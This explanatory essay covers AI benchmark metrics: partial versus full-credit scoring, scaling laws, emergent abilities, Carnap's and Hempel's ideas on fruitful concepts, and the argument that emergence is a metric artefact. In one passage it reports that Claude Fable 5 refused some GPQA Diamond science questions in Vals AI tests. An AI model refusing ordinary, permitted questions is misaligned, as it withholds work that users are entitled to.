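# Descriptive usefulness and predictive value of AI benchmark metrics

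## What a benchmark score reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring procedure, that people use to compare AI models. The tasks may be arithmetic problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions or several weeks of office work. The rule that turns a model's outputs into a numerical score is called a metric. People use these scores to describe what current models can do and to predict what future models will do. A law firm choosing software wants to know what a model can do now. A developer deciding how large a model to train next, or a government preparing for what such a model might do, wants to know how ability grows and when a new ability will appear. A metric that is useful for describing current models can be almost useless for predicting future ones.

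The choice of metric can greatly change a model's score on the same work. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, introduced a benchmark of 91 office tasks. In each task, a model sorts through emails, Slack messages and spreadsheets to produce something like a financial model or a board presentation. Graders check the result against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed a larger share of the criteria than any other model. The strongest tier of models, which Fable 5 headed, passed on average about 55 percent of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40 percent of those that needed five or more source files. But if a task counts only when every criterion is met, Fable 5 scored 3 percent.

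The two counts differ even more on legal work. Harvey LAB-AA consists of 120 legal tasks built at Harvey, a legal AI company. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Fable 5 satisfied 93.6 percent of the individual criteria, and all the criteria on 14.2 percent of the tasks. Long rubrics can produce a gap this large. If a model passed each of 30 criteria independently with probability 0.936, it would pass all of them about 14 percent of the time (0.936^30). With 60 criteria, the same model would pass them all about 2 percent of the time. Real failures cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but an all-criteria rate clearly depends on how many criteria the rubric's writers included.

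The order of the models can also change depending on the metric. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of only four models that passed more than 90 percent of the criteria, but it fully completed 5.0 percent of tasks, compared with 6.7 percent for MiniMax-M3, which was not one of the four.

### Items, metric and averaging

Anyone who produces a benchmark score has chosen the items, the metric and a way of averaging over the items. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) make finer distinctions between the task, the test dataset, the criterion (what makes an output good, such as correctness or fluency) and the metric, defined as a mathematical function that quantifies a criterion. They warn that evaluators who confuse the criterion with the metric can no longer ask whether the metric was a good one. For example, the criterion "a sound legal report"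 can be quantified by the share of tasks with every rubric item passed or by the share of rubric items passed.

A benchmark's items affect its scores even when the metric stays the same. On AA-Briefcase, pass rates fell for every tier of model as a check required more files, but they fell least for the strongest models. Adding more multi-file checks would therefore lower all the scores and change the gap between strong and weak models.

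Metrics differ mainly in how they treat work that is partly right. Partial credit makes it possible to tell weak models apart. For example, Artificial Analysis' *How Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026) listed rubric pass rates of 14.8, 18.7, 19.3 and 21.4 percent for four models well below the frontier. Some metrics combine partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software workflows, Artificial Analysis gives a model the percentage of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke a guardrail (something the task required it to leave intact).

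A later version of the legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, has a similar rule. On its leaderboard, a task earns no credit if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed 96.0 percent of the criteria, the highest rate among the fifteen leading entries, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and came tenth with a headline score of 8.9 percent. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 passed slightly fewer criteria (94.4 percent) but averaged 0.03 material hallucinations and came first with 20.8 percent. The hallucination rule therefore accounts for part of the gap between criteria pass rates and headline scores, and these figures are not comparable with those from July.

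A combined score can hide differences between models. The headline score on AA-Briefcase is an Elo rating, which converts wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons into points. It combines the rubric results with separate ratings for analysis and presentation. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it called the model effectively tied with Claude Opus 5, at 1,694 points to 1,685. Fable 5.1 led on analytical quality (2,025 to 1,980) but trailed on presentation (1,495 to 1,572), so a buyer who cares mostly about slides would rank Opus 5 first.

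That rating feeds into the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations. The index's designers chose to subtract 500 from the Elo rating, divide by 2,000 and give the result a weight of 15 percent. A rating of 1,811, which put Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the top of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard, would become 0.656 and add about 9.8 points to an index out of 100.

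A broad average can also hide a large change on one benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes tests by the firm Vals AI in which Fable 5 refused some questions and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and its rank there fell from second to 94th. The two GPQA Diamond scores are not based on the same outputs, since the higher one includes answers from the older model.

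### Six common metrics

The arithmetic question 17 × 24 can show how the usual metrics work. The correct answer is 408. Suppose model A assigns a probability of 0.40 to 406, 0.30 to 408, 0.20 to 398 and 0.10 to 418. Its most probable answer is 406, which is wrong.

Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise, so 406 gets 0. A strict comparison would also give 0 to a full sentence containing the right number, so evaluators often extract the final answer first.

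Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the correct option. If the four numbers above were the options, model A would pick 406 and get no credit for the question. Guessing yields 25 percent on average with four options and 10 percent with ten, so an accuracy of 30 percent is slightly above chance on a four-option test but three times chance on a ten-option test.

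The log-probability of the correct answer is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that answer, here ln 0.30 = −1.20. A perfect value is 0. The measure does not depend on which answer ranked first. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an answer of several tokens, evaluators add up the logarithms of the successive token probabilities.

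The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and their true values. The true value is 1 for 408 and 0 for the other options, so model A scores 0.40² + 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.70. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gave a wrong option a probability of 1 would score 2.

Token edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the target. If the target is 408 and each digit is a token, 406 and 508 are both one substitution away, although 406 is off by 2 and 508 is off by 100. The distance measures how alike two strings are, regardless of the size of the arithmetic error.

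To measure a pass rate over repeated samples, an evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts the successes. Artificial Analysis mostly uses pass@1, the average over all attempts. Model A would get about 0.30 on this question in the long run. If a model succeeds on three of five attempts, its pass@1 is 0.6. The same five attempts would score 1 if the evaluator required at least one success, and 0 if the evaluator required all five to succeed, a standard known as pass^5.

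Now take a somewhat better model, B, which puts 0.39 on 406, 0.38 on 408, 0.15 on 398 and 0.08 on 418.

| Metric | Better if | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | higher | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | higher | 0 | 0 |
| Token edit distance | lower | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | higher | −1.20 | −0.97 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Expected pass@1 over many samples | higher | 0.30 | 0.38 |

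The models have identical scores in the first three rows. If a third model moved another hundredth or two of probability from 406 to 408, its most likely answer would become 408 and exact match would go from 0 to 1, but the log-probability would barely change. That change in the answer matters to someone who sees only what the model writes down, while the lower rows are more useful for tracking progress.

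### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that comes next, so it applies the log-probability metric to ordinary text, and lower is better. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to three successive tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their mean, 1.46.

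This loss falls with scale in a very regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its training compute, and one common form is a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is the training compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. On logarithmic axes, L − E falls along a straight line with slope −α. Researchers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A and α that fit best, and use them to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

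The exponents tend to be small, so reducing the loss substantially takes a lot of compute. If α = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by about 11 percent, and halving L − E takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The curve is still dependable. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that earlier researchers had traced such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude.

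People outside laboratories generally want to know a model's downstream scores, which are its results on tasks they care about, rather than its pretraining loss. These scores do not always follow the loss in any obvious way.

### Capability emergence

Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and added that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating a scaling law from the small models. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

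Wei and colleagues gave three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication as one example of an ability that appears abruptly as training compute increases. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOPs, five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds and did not treat them as fixed properties of an ability.

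The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, and it scored above chance. GPT-3's flat scores across model sizes had therefore not shown that a different kind of model was needed.

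The word "emergence" covers two separate claims here. Sharpness concerns the shape of the curve: the score rises steeply over a narrow range of scale. Unpredictability concerns what people could have known: nobody holding the small models' results could have forecast the rise. The two can come apart. Ice melts sharply at 0 °C, and everyone knows in advance that it will. A score that gains two points with each doubling of compute, and then stops for reasons that no one foresaw, is gradual and unpredictable. (Wei and colleagues also use "unpredictable" in a looser sense, for abilities that no one deliberately included in the training.)

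The definition also doesn't imply unpredictability as directly as Wei and colleagues' wording suggests. If small models all score at chance, extending that flat line will miss the rise, but some other measurement on the same models might still have helped predict it. Wei and colleagues looked for one on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. They found that cross-entropy loss on the correct answers was already improving at scales where exact match and accuracy were near chance. They did not think this settled much, since it neither explained the jumps nor let them predict where a jump would come, and they doubted that all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jumps. Other researchers have since argued that the metric itself creates them.

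Similarly, 13 of the 28 models on the legal benchmark completed no task in full at launch. For a firm that needs finished documents, a score of zero describes all 13 correctly. But an evaluator can't use it to rank them or guess which will soon finish its first task, even though most of the 28 passed a majority of the individual criteria. A score that describes a model well may still hide a regularity in how its ability grows.

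## Two standards for a metric: describing performance and supporting laws

Evaluators can judge a metric by two separate standards. Descriptive usefulness is how well the metric describes what a model does now, in terms that matter for a user's decision. Theoretical fertility is how far results stated in the metric lead to regularities, forecasts or explanations that hold beyond the data already collected. Neither term is standard in AI evaluation, although philosophers of science have long discussed a concept close to theoretical fertility.

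A metric is useful to someone if knowing its value would help them make a better decision, so its usefulness depends on the decision. Suppose a law firm has a lawyer check every draft. On Harvey LAB-AA, Fable 5 satisfied 93.6 percent of the criteria, so it would leave about three faults in a document with 50 criteria, and the firm could use this to estimate how long corrections will take. The rate of fully correct documents, 14.2 percent, would help less, since most drafts would need some work. But if the firm wants to send drafts out unchecked, the 14.2 percent matters most, because it means about six drafts in seven would go out with at least one fault.

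Fertility depends on whether the metric's values are related in some regular way to results that nobody has seen yet, rather than on a particular decision.

### Three grades of fertility

The lowest grade of predictive value is self-prediction, where a metric's past values predict its values later in time or at larger scale. The forecast should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will score the same as the last one. If a benchmark's best score was 40, 50 and 60 in three successive years, a straight line predicts 70 for the fourth year and the simple rule predicts 60. A result of 70 would be modest evidence that the metric supports laws. The scaling laws for pretraining loss are much stronger evidence because they hold over a very wide range of compute.

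A metric may predict only its own values, so it is a stronger result if it also predicts other outcomes, such as scores on a different test or the hours an engineer saves. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, describe an example from the wine trade. Merchants sell red Bordeaux long before it is ready to drink, at a price that depends largely on what experts think of the young wine's taste. The economist Orley Ashenfelter instead used the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rainfall of the previous winter to forecast the later price. His formula was more than 90 percent accurate, much better than the price of the young wine. An expert's tasting notes describe a wine better than weather data do, but the weather data are more useful to someone who plans to keep the bottle for twenty years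 and then sell it.

The highest grade is an explained law, where the metric enters a law and people know why it holds. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises in proportion to its absolute temperature, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Physicists can also use this explanation to predict where the law will fail, which they couldn't do from a fitted line alone. At high pressure, the molecules are close enough together for their size and mutual attraction to matter, so pressure is no longer proportional to temperature.

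Scaling laws have only part of such an explanation. The irreducible loss E has a clear explanation, but researchers get the exponent α only by fitting it to data. Several theories try to explain α, but none is generally accepted, so no one can predict from theory at what scale the curve might bend.

A metric can also reach a higher grade without reaching the lower one. Today's air pressure helps to forecast whether it will rain tomorrow, but it is a poor guide to next month's air pressure. Predictive value, which covers both self-prediction and the prediction of other outcomes, is the part of fertility that an evaluator can score by comparing forecasts with results. An explanation is harder to score, except by testing what it implies for untried conditions.

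### Carnap on fish and temperature

The idea of fertility comes mostly from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who asked when an exact concept is a good replacement for a vague everyday one. Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of a chapter that appeared in 1950, called this replacement explication and gave four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to be used in most of the same cases, though considerable differences are acceptable. The rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws. And it should be as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap gave simplicity the least weight, since scientists use many complicated concepts and mostly consider simplicity when two concepts seem about equally fruitful.

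Carnap wrote that "fish" in everyday speech used to mean roughly any animal that lives in water, so it was correct to call a whale a fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called Piscis. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills, and so excludes whales and seals. Zoologists could have written an equally exact definition that included whales and seals and was closer to ordinary usage. They chose Piscis because animals that merely live in water have too little in common to support many general statements. Carnap considered a concept more fruitful the more other concepts it can be connected to through observed facts. A harbour authority worried about collisions would still find the older concept more useful, because it includes whales.

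Carnap's other main example is temperature. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then judged which were warmer, and finally gave them numbers. Carnap required the numbers to agree with people's sensations in most cases but not all. Suppose someone enters the same mildly heated room twice, once from an overheated room and once from the cold. The room may feel warmer the second time even though the thermometer shows no change, and people have learned to trust the thermometer. It also detects differences that are too small to feel. Scientists could have defined temperature so that any two bodies that feel equally warm have the same temperature. This would have matched the everyday concept better, but it would have complicated the measurements and the laws.

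Temperature was worth measuring because it turned out to appear in many important laws. Carnap's account relies only on the thermometer and doesn't need a theory of what heat is. Physicists found laws relating temperature to the volume and pressure of a gas before they agreed that heat was the motion of molecules. They could therefore use temperature to predict other quantities well before they could explain the laws involved.

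Carnap noted that psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity exactly by describing the test that measures it, hoping to find laws that connect the test's values with other quantities. When they found none, they dropped the quantity as unfruitful. A benchmark is also an exact description of a test, but this doesn't guarantee that its scores will be regularly related to anything else. Carnap thought the search should continue after such a failure, because a comparison may still be useful even if a number isn't. If scientists had been able to measure temperature but had found no important laws containing it, they would have kept only the concept "warmer". Similarly, an evaluator might trust a benchmark to show which of two models is better without reading anything into the size of the gap.

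Similarity and fruitfulness tend to conflict. Dutilh Novaes and Reck interpret fruitfulness partly as predictive power, since a concept that lets people state many general laws also lets them make many testable predictions. They argue that a new concept adds knowledge only where it departs from the old one, so a fruitful explication should aim for some mismatch. This helps explain why metrics that are good for forecasting can look strange to people who want to know what a model can do. For example, the probability that a model assigns to "408" is further from the ordinary idea of being able to multiply than a count of correct answers is.

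According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's approach because he thought that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come only from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once people state them exactly. This reply works less well for AI models. "Will this contract hold up in court?" is a good question even though it is a bit vague, and a client who gets an answer in log-probabilities can fairly complain that the evaluator has changed the subject. A fertile metric can stand in for a useful one only if someone has shown how the two are related.

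### Hempel's systematic import

Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, made a similar point in arguing against operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this view in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that, for Bridgman, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light were strictly two concepts. He allowed scientists to use one name for both as long as the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both applied.

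Hempel replied in 1966 that this would produce endless separate concepts of length, temperature and other quantities, whereas one aim of science is a simple, unified account of observations. He compared scientific concepts to the knots in a net and laws to the threads between them. A concept has systematic import to the extent that laws connect it with other concepts. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, lecture notes on Hempel's book, summarises his conclusion that systematic import matters no less than empirical import, a concept's connection with observation and testing.

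An example usually credited to Hempel's earlier book of 1952 is a person's height multiplied by their age. Someone who is 40 years old and 1.75 metres tall has a value of 70 metre-years, and so does someone who is 50 years old and 1.40 metres tall. The number is easy to calculate, and everyone will get the same answer. But no known law contains it, and height and age used as two separate variables would predict anything about a person at least as well as their product. A concept can also be valuable even when it is hard to measure. *Learning*, an article about defining that word across several sciences, points out that "atom" and "gene" were immensely valuable concepts although scientists at first found it hard to define them by any measurement.

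Bridgman's caution is good advice for describing a model. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond depended heavily on how Vals AI handled refusals, so a reader needs to know the procedure behind the number. But if every prompt format, piece of testing software and benchmark version defined its own quantity, evaluators would have many exact descriptions but no regularities, and they could infer nothing from one test about another. Hempel also thought that scientists should revise a measuring procedure when a growing theory shows that it is only approximate. Evaluators do something like this when they correct a faulty answer key. They assume that there is an ability which the old key measured badly, and an operationalist who took Bridgman's 1927 definition literally could not make that assumption.

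### Reliability and validity

People who design psychological tests have their own vocabulary for good and bad measures, and parts of it overlap with fertility.

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. The product of height and age is extremely reliable and leads nowhere, so reliability doesn't produce fertility. But a lack of it does limit fertility. Dutilh Novaes and Reck report that expert radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray on different days contradict their earlier verdict 20 percent of the time, and any forecast that uses those verdicts will suffer from the same noise. A standard formula in test theory gives the size of the effect:

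r_observed = r_true × √(R_x × R_y)

Here r_true is the correlation that two quantities would have without measurement error, and r_observed is their correlation in the data. R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that is not measurement error. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.5, its expected correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome is at most about 0.71 (√0.5), however strong the true relationship is.

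Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is an interesting question only if the ability is more than a score on the test. A strict operationalist would consider every test of reasoning valid automatically, because "reasoning" would mean whatever the test measures.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They looked at which phenomenon each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. Many of the benchmarks relied on vague or disputed definitions of what they measured, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The paper's eight recommendations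 include defining the phenomenon, keeping other abilities from influencing the score, and explaining why the test is a valid measure.

This is good evidence that many benchmarks measure less than their names suggest, but it is not evidence about fertility, because the reviewers did not test whether the scores forecast anything. A benchmark called a reasoning test might measure how much a model remembers from textbooks. It would then have poor construct validity, but its scores could still forecast results on school exams very well. The question of validity hardly arises for pretraining loss, since nobody presents it as a measure of reasoning or honesty. Validity and fertility are closer in the work of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologists who developed the theory of construct validity in 1955. They thought that a test's validity depends partly on the laws that connect it with other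 measures, which is much the same as Hempel's systematic import.

Predictive validity is the closest of these notions to fertility. It is the correlation between people's scores on a test and a later outcome, such as their grades. In a typical study from Meehl's 1954 review, trained counsellors predicted first-year students' grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could also see school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

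This is a case of predicting other outcomes, but a correlation across students shows only which students are likely to do better than others, not how much next year's students will improve. The same is true of AI models. Suppose three models pass 50, 70 and 90 percent of the criteria on a benchmark and fully complete 0, 1 and 8 percent of the tasks. The criteria pass rate ranks the models correctly, so by the usual standard it has excellent predictive validity. But a developer can't tell from these three results alone whether a model that passes 95 percent of the criteria will complete 12 or 40 percent of the tasks.

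### A metric for each combination

The table gives one metric for each combination of the two standards, from the point of view of someone choosing a model for office or legal work. Other people would fill in some of the cells differently.

| | Fertile | Not fertile |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful** | Time horizon | Share of tasks completed in full |
| **Not useful** | Pretraining loss | Exact match on the raw output |

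Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A manager can compare it with the length of the jobs she wants to hand over. Researchers have also fitted a growth trend to its values for successive models, which makes it a candidate for self-prediction. It is less clear whether it also predicts other outcomes, so this is the most tentative of the four placements.

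If nobody will check the work, a firm needs to know the share of tasks a model completes in full. This completion rate is hard to base a forecast on because it stays at or near zero for many models and depends heavily on the length of the rubric. Someone could forecast a better model's completion rate from its pass rate on single criteria and the length of the rubric, but the current completion rate would add nothing to that forecast. It may well become more useful for forecasting once most models score well above zero.

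Pretraining loss is the reverse. A buyer who hears that the loss fell from 1.90 to 1.85 learns nothing about contracts or spreadsheets, and can't even compare the figure directly with that of another developer who splits text into tokens differently. Yet its scaling laws make it a strong case of self-prediction. (It is useful to the engineers who train the model, for whom a sudden rise in the loss is a sign that something has gone wrong.)

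The last cell contains exact match without a step to extract the answer first. On arithmetic questions, this score depends on both calculation and phrasing, so it describes neither well. A developer could also raise it a lot by training the model to reply with bare numbers, so a trend in the score may reflect only a change in style. The metric is useful to a programmer whose software accepts only a bare number, and for that programmer it would move up a row.

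### Are there really two standards?

Someone might object that forecasting is one use of metrics, so fertility is just a kind of usefulness. This is partly right. A metric with no predictive value is of little use to a government preparing for models that don't exist yet, and such a government would mostly rate metrics the same way by either standard. Carnap could probably have accepted the point too, at least on the reading that Dutilh Novaes and Reck favour, where explication ultimately serves practical ends.

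The two standards need different evidence, even if one person cares about both. An evaluator can test today's models on a firm's own work to find out whether a metric describes them well enough for the firm's purposes. These tests can't show how the metric will behave for a model ten times larger. For that, the evaluator needs results from many models of different sizes or dates, and some reason to expect the pattern to continue. Even someone who thinks all value is practical in the end has a reason to keep two words, because calling both standards "usefulness" would make it easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

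A harder objection is that nobody can know whether a metric is fertile until long after they have had to choose it. Chen (2026) accepts something like this in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which applies Carnap's four requirements to AI. Chen wants a definition of intelligence that allows fair comparisons between people and machines, and examines six candidates: performance on IQ tests, complex problem solving, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and making predictions. The time someone takes to run 100 metres is exact, but it would fail Carnap's similarity requirement as a definition of intelligence. A definition that relied on "memory" would be inexact, because the word means different things for people and for computers.

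Chen finds the definition based on prediction the most promising of the six but thinks it fails to explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. Chen therefore proposes an "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, and concludes that this is the most satisfactory definition available. That conclusion can only be provisional as far as fruitfulness is concerned, since fruitfulness depends, according to Chen, on how many scientific theories eventually connect with the definition. In the meantime, Chen relies on signs such as testability, but a testable definition can still lead to no laws, as with the psychological quantities that Carnap described.

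Hindsight is less of a problem for benchmark metrics than for definitions of intelligence, because evaluators can simulate it. They can fit a curve to the scores of models released before some date, or below some size, and check its forecasts against newer or larger models whose results they had set aside. This lets them measure predictive value now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fruitfulness was also a matter of degree for Carnap, so a metric with a decent record on such tests can count as somewhat fruitful without any guarantee about the future. The tests can't show that the pattern will hold under a new training method or a much larger jump in scale. A law with a known explanation would help more with that, but AI evaluation has few candidates.

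Trying many metrics also makes it easy to pass the tests by luck. If a researcher tries 20 worthless metrics, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20, if the metrics are independent). A report that mentions only the metric that passed will look like a discovery. To avoid this, researchers should choose the metric and the forecasting rule before they look at the results they set aside.

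## The argument that sudden jumps in ability come from the metric

Wei and colleagues doubted that all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jumps they had collected. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric probably did. Their argument has four premises:

1. Within a family of models, the loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as the models get larger.
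2. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy turn this smooth improvement into a score that stays low over a wide range of sizes and then rises quickly.
3. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that rarely succeeds will usually score exactly zero.
4. The published jumps appear almost entirely under metrics of this kind, and they disappear when researchers score the same outputs with a smoother metric or use a larger test.

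They concluded that the published jumps probably came from how researchers had measured the models, not from sudden changes in the models. They also pointed out that testing only a few large models makes any rise look more abrupt.

This conclusion covers only the published cases. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that large language models can't have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a bolder claim to the public in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The four premises don't support this. They imply that some metric would have improved smoothly before the jump, but a forecaster also needs to know beforehand which metric to watch. Critics complain that researchers pick the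 smooth one in hindsight.

Later researchers mostly credit the paper with a weaker result than its title suggests. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites it as showing that "some" apparent emergent abilities disappear under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats the critique as foundational, but reports simultaneous sudden changes in several continuous measures, such as word length. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists discontinuous leaps as a defining feature of emergent abilities.

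### From loss to exact match

Suppose a model has N parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and that its average loss on each token of the correct answer follows a power law:

ℓ(N) = (c / N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. The formula has no irreducible part because a sum has only one right answer, so a good enough model could in principle predict it perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues used a power law as an illustration, but their argument requires only a smooth decline.

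Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so the probability of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−ℓ(N))

An exact match on an answer of L tokens requires every token to be right. If the errors are independent and each token is equally hard, then

Exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × ℓ(N))

Token edit distance counts the wrong tokens instead. If the model writes an answer of the right length, the expected distance is about

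Edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

The table gives the values for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 74% | 0.3 |

The steps from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.70 to 0.90 each remove two wrong tokens, but the first raises exact match by less than 3 percentage points and the second by 32. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might think the model had suddenly learned the task between the second row and the third.

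If model size is on a logarithmic axis, the formula implies that longer answers move the curve to the right without making it steeper. Making the answer ten times longer multiplies L × ℓ by ten, and a larger model can make up for this by having a tenth of the loss. With a = 0.5, that requires 100 times as many parameters. Small models that are already visibly improving on one-digit answers will still be close to zero on ten-digit ones.

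The speed of the rise depends on the exponent a. Exact match goes from 2.8 to 74 percent when the loss falls by a factor of about 12. With a = 0.5, this takes roughly 140 times as many parameters, which could look like a jump on a graph that spans several orders of magnitude. With a = 0.05, it takes about 10^21 times as many, which would not look sudden. Pretraining loss tends to have small exponents, so its smooth decline can't produce abrupt jumps through this formula alone. For a jump to appear, the loss on the task's answers has to fall much faster than the average loss on ordinary text.

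The first premise is therefore a claim about each task, and the scaling laws for pretraining loss don't establish it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that pretraining loss is an average over many documents with different losses, and that the loss on a test answer can also depend on how well the model generalises to text unlike anything in its training data.

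Multiple-choice accuracy, by contrast, is discontinuous on a single question. The score changes from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes more probable than every wrong one, as it nearly did for model B on 17 × 24. But a benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, and if the change happens at a different model size on each question, the average will rise gradually. The average jumps only if many questions change at about the same size, and the discontinuity on each question doesn't explain why they would. This gap in the argument is important because multiple-choice accuracy is one of the two metrics behind most of the published jumps.

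### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit numbers.

Under exact match, the models' scores jumped on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly from model to model. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on exact match. As expected, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the number of digits in the answer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to that number.

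Both metrics scored the same outputs, so any difference in the curve's shape must come from the metric. This is strong evidence that exact match can make steady progress look sudden. It is weaker evidence that there was no sudden improvement, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A curve through four points would look much the same if the error rate had dropped abruptly somewhere in that gap.

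The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues used the benchmark's formula for an emergence score, which divides the total change in score across model sizes by the typical change between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared change). A model family that scores 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, from smallest to largest, has an emergence score of 4, while one that scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 gets 40.

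BIG-Bench had 39 preferred metrics, and at most five of them produced high emergence scores. A high score only suggests a jump, so the researchers also looked at a list of cases that Jason Wei, the first author of the emergence paper, had annotated by hand. These cases occurred under four metrics, with more than 92 percent of the cases under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

The 92 percent would mean more if readers knew how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. If 92 percent of all results on the benchmark used them, jumps would be no more common under them than under the others. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scored the same task with several metrics, and that the jumps did not appear under the other metrics.

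"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tests whether changing the metric removes a jump, using Google's LaMDA models because their outputs were available through BIG-Bench. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

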